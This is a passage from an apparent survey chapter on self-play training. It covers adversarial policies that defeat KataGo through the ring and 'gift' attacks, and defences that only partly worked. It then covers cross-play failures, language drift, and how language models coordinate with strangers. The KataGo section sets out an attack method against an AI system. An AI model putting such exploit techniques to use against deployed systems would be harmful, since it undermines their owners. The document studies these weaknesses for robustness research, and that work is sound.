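These results do not prove that a neural network trained on Go is hard to beat. The regret bound compares a player with every possible strategy, and Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> positions. Training visits only a tiny fraction of them, mostly those that arise when copies play each other. If both copies wrongly evaluate a group of stones as safe, neither will try to capture it, and the results of their games will not reveal the mistake. The guarantee also applies to the average policy. To play that policy, a program would have to draw one of its past versions at random before each game, whereas AlphaZero plays with its latest network.

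There was still some reason to expect that a Go program that beats every professional would rarely lose to a weak player. In a non-transitive game such as rock-paper-scissors, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) discusses an argument by Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues that games like Go become more transitive as the players get stronger.

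Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained a new network, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started with random weights and first faced older, weaker versions of KataGo. During its tree search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights.

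Their first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It led KataGo to pass too early, then passed too, ending the game while the adversary was ahead under Tromp–Taylor scoring. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and trained a second adversary.

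The second one got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture. With 4,096 search simulations per move, which made it much stronger than any human, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million simulations per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games, whereas a minimax player would have won at least half.

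Human amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so the rock-paper-scissors pattern occurs even when one of the players is superhuman. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from its game records and used it, without help from a computer, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server.

KataGo's particular design probably isn't the whole explanation. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Wang and colleagues describe a separate attack by Finbarr Timbers and colleagues on a replica of AlphaZero. That attack won 90% of games when the replica did not search and 65% when the replica used 800 simulations per move.

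### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, a network trained this way had won all 50 test games against the original adversary, using only 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 simulations per move.

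Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks from the same programme and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and one figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

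| Defence | Attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (2022) | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
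| Ring and "gift" positions in training (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The other attacks are variations on the ring. Human players find these variations similar and about equally easy to stop, but a network that had learned to stop one often lost to the next.

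The defences did help. New attacks took more computing power, and the new attacker in the nine-round experiment hardly ever won once KataGo searched more deeply. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any single fixed attack takes little computing power, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender.

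The vision transformer also lost, so convolutional networks cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because training against a single opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way may discourage exploration. This is plausible, but their experiments did not compare self-play with another training method, and they acknowledge that the weakness could come from deep learning more generally. Training against a varied population of opponents might work better, though they did not test this.

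KataGo also lost a match to a person in July 2026, for a different reason. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start in the deciding game, as 信報財經新聞 (2026) reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*. Shin had five hours for that game, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. Shin began with an estimated lead of 18.5 points and won by 11.5, so KataGo gained about seven points on him. A stronger player giving a large handicap might lose this way, and the game was a contest over territory with no fierce fighting, so the loss is not evidence of another blind spot.

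### Where the proof breaks outside zero-sum games

The attacks on KataGo show how far a trained network can be from equilibrium. Outside two-player zero-sum games, even an exact equilibrium may offer no protection. The proof uses *u*₂ = −*u*₁ to infer that if player two cannot gain by switching, the switch cannot hurt player one. Without that condition, the inference fails because player two's reward does not determine player one's.

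Suppose Ben drives home every day by either the bridge or the tunnel, which take the same time. Anna can either wait at the bridge for a lift or take the bus.

| | Ben: bridge | Ben: tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: waits | 3, 0 | −3, 0 |
| Anna: takes the bus | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game has an equilibrium in which Anna waits and Ben uses the bridge. If Ben switches to the tunnel, his reward stays the same, but Anna's falls from 3 to −3. In a zero-sum game, Anna's reward would have stayed the same too.

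A zero-sum game with three players can have the same problem. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) describes a game in which one player can relax or defend, and each of the two others attacks either that player or the other attacker. In one equilibrium, the first player relaxes, the other two attack each other, and everyone gets 0. If one attacker switches to attacking the relaxed player, the gain from that attack exactly offsets the loss from being open to the other attacker. The attacker's payoff stays at 0, but the relaxed player loses.

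Low regret also guarantees less outside two-player zero-sum games. *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) shows that average play approaches a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, but in general only a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over the players' joint actions in which no player can expect to gain by committing to one fixed action before seeing the draw, while the others follow it.

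Such an equilibrium can be bad for everyone. Suppose two friends each choose between an old messaging app and a new one. They get 1 each if both choose the old app, 10 each if both choose the new one, and nothing if they choose differently. If both always use the old app, neither has any regret, because switching alone would have earned nothing. They could keep using it forever and miss nine tenths of the possible reward.

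The players' actions may also depend on each other in a way that disappears when they meet someone new. In the dropped-call example, Anna might learn to ring on odd days and Ben on even days. They always get through and have no regret. But each of them rings half the time, and if they ring independently at that rate, they get through on only half the days. MacQueen and Wright point out that separating learned strategies like this can mean they no longer form an equilibrium.

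Self-play can succeed without the guarantee, and programs trained with it have beaten professionals at poker with more than two players. MacQueen and Wright prove that a strategy learned through low-regret self-play has a limited loss against new opponents if two conditions hold. The first is that the game is close to a collection of two-player constant-sum games, in which the two rewards always add up to the same number. The second is that every equilibrium of the whole game is close to an equilibrium in each of these smaller games. Their experiments on Leduc poker, a small version of poker, suggest that self-play there stays in a region where both conditions roughly hold. This may help explain the success in poker, but it gives little reason to expect the same in games where the players mainly need to cooperate.

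### Noam Brown's argument about language models

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped build the first superhuman programs for no-limit poker, applied this reasoning to language models in a June 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He compared training on internet text to AlphaGo's imitation of human games, and the extra computation that reasoning models spend on an answer to AlphaGo's search. The remaining step was self-play, and Brown understood why people expected it to take language models to superintelligence.

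Brown objected that Go is a two-player zero-sum game, where self-play converges to a minimax strategy, the kind of strategy the designers want. He called this convergence guaranteed, which is true of idealised learning methods but not of every trained network, as the attacks on KataGo show. He also said that outside these games even a perfect minimax policy may not be useful, and this point does not depend on how well training works.

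The choice of goal can matter even in a zero-sum game such as poker. A player can use the equilibrium strategy, which poker players call "game theory optimal" and which no opponent can beat on average. Or the player can exploit an opponent's weaknesses, for instance by bluffing often against someone who folds too easily. This can win more money, but it creates weaknesses that the opponent can exploit in turn. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random breaks even on average against someone who always plays paper, while playing scissors wins every time. But an opponent who has played paper five times may be trying to draw out scissors in order to play rock next.

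Brown's poker programs used the equilibrium strategy. They beat the best players in the world and also beat weak ones, though often by less than a human expert would have, because they did not adapt to their opponents. Adapting required too much data. Brown recalled that in the mid-2010s a program needed about 10,000 hands to build a good profile of an opponent, while a skilled person could get a good sense of one within a dozen. In Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation, Brown found that the equilibrium approach did not work well and that his program had to adapt to the people it played with. He compared not adapting to joining a table where everyone is speaking French and continuing to speak English.

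He concluded that self-play would be harder to apply outside two-player zero-sum games, but he did not say it was impossible. He thought the main difficulty was deciding what to optimise. Even a zero-sum contest can reward the wrong thing, for example when a model sets its opponent 30-digit multiplications because they are hard.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports an experiment that supports his point about defensive policies. The researchers trained attackers to minimise the rewards of fixed partners in a coin-collecting game. In a zero-sum game, such an attacker would have to play well. In this non-zero-sum game, it collected no coins, and every partner scored zero, however good the partner's policy was. When the attackers had to act rationally, they stopped sabotaging the game and exposed real differences between the partners. A tutor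 trained for the worst possible pupil would face the same problem, because that pupil could refuse to learn anything.

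## Cooperative conversation and the private conventions of copies

When two players share a reward, as a tutor and a pupil largely do, a copy of the policy is too easy a partner because it has all the same habits, including the arbitrary ones. If a policy has learned to cough as a signal for its partner to wait, its copy will respond correctly. Such a rule is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if the partner uses it too. Self-play fully rewards any convention the copies agree on, however odd, so a high training score may show only that the policy works well with itself.

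Researchers therefore use cross-play, which pairs policies from separate training runs. Zero-shot coordination means doing well with a new partner at the first meeting, without any prior agreement.

In a zero-sum game, one player's mistake helps the other, but when the players share a reward, it hurts both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a program moves first and a person replies. The program picks the branch where a good reply would earn both players 8, but the person makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

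### Ten levers and five words

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without talking, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

A pair of copies soon settles on one of the nine identical levers and scores 1 every time. Chance events in training determine which one, so two separate runs match with probability 1/9 and average 0.11 in cross-play. If both runs had settled on the tenth lever, they would have scored 0.9, because it is the only lever that differs from the rest. But training to maximize the team score will never lead to that choice. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the self-play policies scored 1 with themselves and failed completely with policies from other runs.

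A simple signalling game is closer to conversation. Anna sees one of five pictures and sends Ben one of five made-up words. Ben then picks a picture, and both score 1 if it is the one Anna saw. Any code that gives each picture its own word is perfect, and there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 such codes. With *k* words and *k* pictures, there are *k*! such codes.

Now suppose Anna comes from one training run and Ben from another. If each run is equally likely to end at any of the codes, each picture has a 1/*k* chance of getting the same word in both runs. On average, then, one of the *k* pictures is understood, which is 20% with five words. The table shows how many of the 120 codes Ben could have learned give each level of understanding.

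| Pictures Ben understands | Number of codes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44 |
| 1 | 45 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 |

Ben would also have been right 20% of the time by ignoring Anna and guessing. Each policy communicates perfectly with its own copies, but when the two policies are paired, their messages are on average no more useful than guessing. A larger vocabulary makes this worse, and with 100 words, strangers would understand 1% of the messages.

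### Cards, kitchens and invented codes

The same thing happens in more complicated games, such as the card game Hanabi. Players see everyone's cards except their own, give each other a limited number of hints about the colours or numbers of the hidden cards, and try to build five stacks in the right order for a maximum of 25 points. Copies can learn conventions that no human would immediately understand. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that tells the partner to play the leftmost card. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used "red" or "yellow" to signal that the partner's newest card was playable.

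In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested policies from separate runs of a standard self-play algorithm that differed only by chance. The policies averaged 24.5 points with their own copies and 15.6 with policies from other runs.

Carroll and colleagues wanted to know what happens when the partner is human. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it for a shared reward. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between people. They split the recordings in two and trained a separate network on each half to imitate the players. The first network served as a training partner, and the second stood in for a human in the tests.

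The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others by population-based training, in which a group of agents play with each other and altered copies of the best replace the worst. A third set of agents learned to cooperate with the first imitation network. The self-play and population agents did much worse when paired with the human stand-in than when paired with themselves, and struggled to match even a network that only imitated people. The agents trained with the first imitation network did much better with the stand-in.

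Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Overall, their advantage was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01 against self-play), though smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people adapted to the agents' habits, which the stand-in could not do.

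The failures were often simple. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually relied on traffic going in one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, for a given part of the task. When a person went the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until the person gave in. In another kitchen, the agents used only the top pot, and waited for the person to take soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one.

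The imitation network could have helped only because it behaved erratically, which forced its partner to cope with more situations. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, since population training should also make agents more robust but did not solve the problem. Their argument only partly rules out this explanation, because the agents in the population had all learned from one another and none had seen a human play.

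Agents that talk can also invent their own codes. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Satwik Kottur and colleagues had one network ask another about an object that only the second could see. The 64 objects covered every combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The questioner had to work out two of these three properties, and the networks shared the reward. With a large vocabulary, they solved the task almost perfectly on the objects used in training. But the answerer used its symbols to label whole objects instead of properties such as "red" or "square", so the code broke down on new combinations. Words for individual properties emerged only after the researchers reduced the vocabulary and removed the answerer's memory of earlier turns.

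### Language drift

A language model starts with a great advantage over these networks because it already shares a language with its future partners. Self-play can erode this advantage. Suppose two copies start with the English names for five pictures, and a chance update makes the speaker a little more likely to say "ball" for the hat. The listener can restore the reward by learning the new meaning. The reward doesn't favor a return to English, because all 120 codes earn the same amount. The movement of trained agents' messages away from ordinary human usage is called language drift, and researchers had already seen it in Deal or No Deal in 2017.

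Human examples can prevent this, but their timing matters. In *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (2020), Ryan Lowe and colleagues found that agents did better when they imitated human language before training by self-play than when they invented a language first and learned the human one afterwards. The signalling game suggests why. Agents that start with self-play have one chance in 120 of finding the human code, and otherwise they must unlearn the code they invented. If they learn the human code first, they already have a perfect solution and gain nothing by replacing it during self-play.

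This order does not remove the problem if the human examples are incomplete. Suppose they teach three of the five words. Both copies guess which of the remaining two words goes with which picture, and they understand each other 80% of the time. Self-play raises this to 100% by letting them agree on the last two words. But there are two ways to assign those words, and only one matches human usage. A human listener is equally likely to understand all five words or only three, which averages 80%, the same as before self-play.

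Real conversation also involves skills that do not depend on an arbitrary code, such as asking the most informative question first. Self-play could improve these skills, and a human partner would benefit as long as the wording stayed intelligible. A higher training score could come from such an improvement or from a better private code. Researchers can distinguish the two by testing the model with a held-out partner, a person or model that took no part in training.

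### Breaking symmetries

Hu and colleagues' solution, other-play, stops the copies from relying on arbitrary labels by using the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping any two of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. According to *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022), the symmetries of Hanabi are the 120 ways of permuting its five colours.

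Ordinary self-play maximises *J*(π₁, π₂), the expected score when the two halves of a policy play together. Other-play maximises

E<sub>φ</sub> [ *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after that relabelling. In the lever game, a policy that always pulls the third lever now meets a partner that pulls a random one of the nine, and scores 1/9. A policy that always pulls the 0.9 lever meets a partner that does the same, and scores 0.9. If the policy picks the 0.9 lever with probability *q* and one of the others otherwise, it scores

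0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9

which is highest at *q* = 1.

During training, each player sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game, so one Hanabi player's blue may be the other's green. The partner can still learn from a hint of "blue" which cards share a colour, because the relabelling changes the cards and the hint together. But the hint can no longer mean "play your leftmost card", because the colour the partner sees varies at random.

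Hu and colleagues also prove that this objective equals the expected score when both players apply random relabellings independently. Giving both players the same relabelling does not change the score, so only the difference between their labels matters. Other-play therefore maximises the cross-play score of two runs that differ only in how they broke the symmetries. In Hanabi, agents trained with other-play scored higher when paired with independently trained agents and, in preliminary tests, with people.

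The method's two main limits are that the designer must supply the symmetries and that discovering them is computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. Their alternative needs no list of symmetries. It trains a hierarchy of policies together, with each level learning to respond to lower ones.

Other-play also discards labels that people would use. In the signalling game, every perfect code scores 1/*k* under other-play, so the method gives no basis for choosing among them. If the five words were English, people could easily choose one. Hu and colleagues deliberately study players who lack such shared context, but in most conversations the speakers have it. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) similarly object in *ConventionPlay* that people often settle on conventions from their own past, even when a solution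 that respects the symmetries exists.

### Training with varied partners

Another approach is to train an agent with many partners that follow different conventions. Fictitious co-play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, first trains several agents in separate self-play runs and saves versions of each from different stages of training. It then trains a new agent to cooperate with all of these versions, weak and strong.

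In a single round of the signalling game, the new agent cannot tell which code a stranger is using, however many codes it has seen. It can adapt only if the interaction is long enough to reveal the partner's convention and the training population includes a similar one.

The second condition often fails. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked kitchen with onions and tomatoes, and a human player who dislikes onions. The agent trained by fictitious co-play added onions to the person's tomatoes, and the resulting soup matched no order and earned nothing.

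Adding more self-play runs may not fix this, because they may all follow similar strategies. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues instead looked for partners that play well with themselves but badly with the existing population. They tested the resulting agent, CoMeDi, in Overcooked with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to outscore an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25 (*p* = 0.045). The result is encouraging, but the test was small and the p-value is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

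Agents can also differ in ways that do not matter. Two cooks may take different routes around a kitchen but both only carry onions. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) therefore asked a language model to describe partners with different strategies, such as one who specialises in filling pots, and to write a program for each. They trained a cooperating agent with these programs and tested it with scripted partners not used in training.

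The table shows each method's score with its worst partner, averaged over five training runs.

| Training partners | Rendezvous | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| Finished self-play agents | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 | 11.2 |
| PopGen | 1.41 | 31.2 |

PopGen and CoMeDi did equally well in the rendezvous task, where two agents must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. PopGen did better in Overcooked, but its lead is unreliable because the standard deviation between runs was 44.6. Its agents did divide their effort more evenly, with each of the four kitchen tasks making up between 21% and 27% of what they did. Agents trained with finished self-play partners or by fictitious co-play put no onions in the pots, so if their partner only served soup, none would get made.

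Sriraman and colleagues noticed a different weakness: if every training partner sticks to one convention, the new agent learns always to give way, even when its partner is willing to switch to something better. A tutor trained this way might go along with a pupil's poor study plan without ever suggesting another.

The method starts from a table of cross-play scores and groups policies that work well with the same partners, treating each group as one convention. It then trains partners that can follow some of these conventions but not others. To score well with these partners, the final agent has to find out which conventions its partner can follow and steer towards the best one they both know. The method did better than fictitious co-play and CoMeDi with partners that could follow more than one convention.

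### Learning human conventions

For conversation with people, the most direct fix is to learn the conventions they already use. Carroll and colleagues did this with their imitation network, although it was a crude model of a person. It sometimes got stuck, so they made it take a random action when it did. It also never adapted to its partner, so an agent training with it could not learn that people adapt. In two kitchens it predicted people poorly, and the agents trained with it gained less in those kitchens. Related work keeps an agent's planning close to a model of human play.

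Written rules can supply conventions too. Many Hanabi players use a published set called the H-Group conventions, which explain, for example, which card a hint refers to when it touches several. Chirra and colleagues gave these rules to language models working as coding agents, which write a program, run it and revise it. The agents wrote Hanabi programs that followed the conventions. The researchers then trained neural networks by self-play with an extra term in the loss:

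*L* = *L*<sub>self-play</sub> + λ · *L*<sub>imitation</sub>

The second term is the cross-entropy between the network's choices and the program's move, and λ was 0.2. The network could still learn from billions of steps of play, but this term penalized departures from the written conventions.

The table compares these hybrid networks with other methods. One of the last two columns uses bots trained on a large collection of human games, and the other uses Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows the H-Group rules.

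| Method | Own copy | Another run | Bots trained on human games | H-Group bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with more randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, H-Group rules given | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
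| Hybrid, using a program by GPT-6 Astra | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Good cross-play, meaning compatibility between separate training runs, is necessary for working with strangers, but the second row shows that it is not sufficient. Encouraging more random choices in training made separate runs almost perfectly compatible, yet the resulting policies did worse with the human-trained bots than ordinary self-play did. All the runs had reached the same non-human convention. Off-belief learning, which interprets a partner's past actions as if they had been random, worked much better with the human-trained bots but not with the H-Group bot.

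The hybrid did well in every column, and it scored higher with the H-Group bot than the bot did with itself (21.1). These partners were programs, so the result does not show how well the hybrid would play with people.

### Language models that meet as strangers

Language models might avoid much of this trouble by choosing whatever a person would find obvious. Two people who must meet in New York without having agreed on a place may both go to a famous landmark. Economists call such an option a focal point.

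*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) compared more than 20 models with people who had answered similar multiple-choice questions in experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The aim was to give the same answer as an unseen partner. The models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. When asked for the most culturally relevant option, the models matched or outperformed people.

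More reasoning did not help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled it. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups, even without joint training.

Being alike helps partners less when they have to act differently, as with the dropped phone call. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing copies of themselves, with no chance to communicate. The scores ran from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. Most models scored above 0 when both players had to choose the same action. When the players had to choose different actions, several smaller models scored below −0.5 because both copies made the same choice. The two stronger models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6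 Luna, did well at both.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise that they have no shared convention. In its game Cat & Dog, Alice sees one of the two animals behind a wall. She can signal to Bob by switching a light on or leaving it off, which loses no points, or remove the wall, which loses 5. The pair gains 10 points if Bob names the right animal and loses 10 if he names the wrong one. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

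If the two have agreed on a code, using the light earns them 10. If each picks a code at random and Bob always guesses, they average 0. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5, so strangers should do that.

Many models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that neither code was better, but then chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. It behaved as if its copies shared a natural code, but they did not reliably share one.

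Hayler and colleagues then instructed both players, in a short set of principles, to avoid any signal that could be swapped for an equally good one. Grok 4.1 Fast had averaged −0.75 with itself, and GPT-5.2 had averaged 4.5. With the principles, both scored 5 every time.

The same advice was harmful in a ten-round version of the game, where players could establish a code in the early rounds and use it later. Grok's total fell from 95.8 to 50 and GPT-5.2's from 82.7 to 50, because they gave up points for certainty in every round. Friends, colleagues, and tutors and pupils all develop shorthand as they talk, so refusing to form conventions would be a serious handicap in a long conversation.

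### Why later results look better

Chirra and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in November 2026. They asked coding agents to write programs that would cooperate with independently written partners. Each agent had two hours and could test its program only in self-play.

One of their tests was Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game in which a cook may not know which soup to make. Wrong deliveries lose points, so scores can be negative. In the first kitchen below, a player can give up points to reveal the recipe. In the second, one cook can demonstrate it by putting ingredients in a shared pot. In the third, the players have to work out a signal during play. Each cell shows an agent's average score with a copy of itself, followed by its average score with an agent from another training run.

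| Method | Reveal the recipe | Demonstrate it | Work out a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 195 / 40 | 194 / −30 |
| Other-play | 122 / 4 | 162 / 62 | 175 / −11 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 / 46 | 45 / 13 | 95 / 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 / 137 | 213 / 211 | 214 / 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 / 134 | 212 / 203 | 231 / 218 |

The coding agents performed almost as well with partners from another run. Programs written by different models also worked together, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the best pair. Some of the programs checked for signs that a partner was not following the expected convention, then tried to establish a new one.

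These runs were not fully independent, since the models had learned from much of the same human writing. Their training data may also have included text about the benchmark, as the Claude models could name all six of its standard kitchens. But GPT-6 Astra could name none, and its programs still beat every earlier method when paired with other runs. The agents also did well in two new kitchens, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the whole result.

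The disagreement with Hayler and colleagues comes partly from the models. The earlier study mainly used older models, such as GPT-5.2, and had them write a program in one attempt. When Chirra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra only one attempt, it still beat the best conventional method in nine of ten environments. The chance to test and revise explains more of the difference. Across three models and ten environments, the agents' revised programs did better than their first attempts when paired with other runs in all 30 comparisons, and better than single-attempt programs in 25.

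The tasks also differ in that a single round of Cat & Dog gives the players no chance to notice and correct a misunderstanding, whereas a game of Overcooked V2 does. Chirra and colleagues did not test Cat & Dog, and Hayler and colleagues found mixed results when newer models chose their own moves in it. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than the older GPT-5.2.

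The effect of greater ability also depended on the instructions. It made the models better at cooperating with strangers when that was the goal. When Chirra and colleagues repeated the Overcooked V2 experiment but asked the agents to maximise their score with a copy, the more capable models scored higher with their copies, and the gap between those scores and their scores with other runs grew, as greater ability made them better at exploiting private conventions.

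## Mixed motives and the choice among possible bargains

When two agents' interests partly conflict, training an agent against a copy of itself can lead to an outcome that is bad for both. It can also lead to a sensible bargain that breaks down when either agent is paired with one that learned a different bargain.

### Why independent learners stop cooperating

In the prisoner's dilemma, Anna and Ben each choose whether to cooperate or defect.

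| | Ben: cooperates | Ben: defects |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Anna: defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Ben cooperates with probability *q*. Anna can expect 3*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 4*q* + 1 from defecting, so her gain from cooperating is

3*q* − (4*q* + 1) = −*q* − 1

This is negative whatever Ben does. If Anna keeps adjusting her policy towards higher reward, she will cooperate less and less, and so will Ben.

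If Anna and Ben both start by cooperating half the time, they average 2.25 each, but once both always defect, they get only 1 each. Each change would have raised the payoff of the player who made it if the other player's strategy had stayed fixed, but both were learning. If Ben cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating lowers Anna's average payoff by 1 + *q* and raises Ben's by 4 − *q*, but her learning rule doesn't count Ben's gain. Making Anna and Ben copies of one network does not help, because the usual rule credits each action only with the reward of the player who took it. The same rule is harmless in Go because the opponent's gains are exactly the player's own losses.

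Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, and Ben will defect forever once Anna has defected. Anna can expect 3/(1 − δ) if she always cooperates and 5 + δ/(1 − δ) if she defects from now on, so cooperating is at least as good when δ is ½ or more. But if Ben always defects, Anna's best reply is still to defect, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium and learners may end up there. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), two reinforcement learners can reach high cooperation if they give enough weight to past experience and future rewards. Otherwise they cooperate little or not at all. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) adds that this kind of cooperation relies on trust, which is hard to restore after a betrayal,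 for people and language models alike.

### Every exact split is stable

Suppose Anna and Ben each demand a share of 10 points. They get what they demanded if the demands add up to 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. If Anna demands 7 and Ben demands 3, neither can gain by changing only their own demand, because asking for more would leave that player with nothing and asking for less would earn less. The same is true of 5 and 5, or any other pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10, so all of these splits are equilibria.

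Suppose three training runs ended at 7–3, 5–5 and 3–7. The table pairs each run's Anna with each run's Ben.

| | Ben demands 3 | Ben demands 5 | Ben demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna demands 7 | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Anna demands 5 | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Anna demands 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |

Players paired with their training partners always split all 10 points. Across all nine pairings, they split an average of 5.8. If Anna learned to demand 7 and meets a Ben who learned to demand 5, she gets nothing, although both strategies worked perfectly in training. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, players who learned different equilibria can be paired without either doing worse, as the minimax proof showed.

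If copies of a model cannot tell which role they have, 5–5 is the only exact split they can reach. Most negotiations offer some difference that could let them settle on another split, such as who speaks first. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four language models play copies of themselves in a game where both players want to spend the evening together, but player A prefers the opera and player B prefers football. When the models answered without reasoning first, the pairs that coordinated went to the opera in almost every round, although player B's prompt showed that football gave B a higher payoff. The order of the options may have contributed. When the models reasoned first, player B began to choose football, and coordination got worse.

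Language models might avoid many clashes by asking for little. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. When different models played each other in bargaining games, their demands mostly ranged from 32% to 51% of the total. Two such demands rarely add up to much more than the total, but two demands near the low end can leave a third of it unclaimed. Training on reward would encourage each model to claim that third, and the reward alone does not determine which model should get it.

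### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

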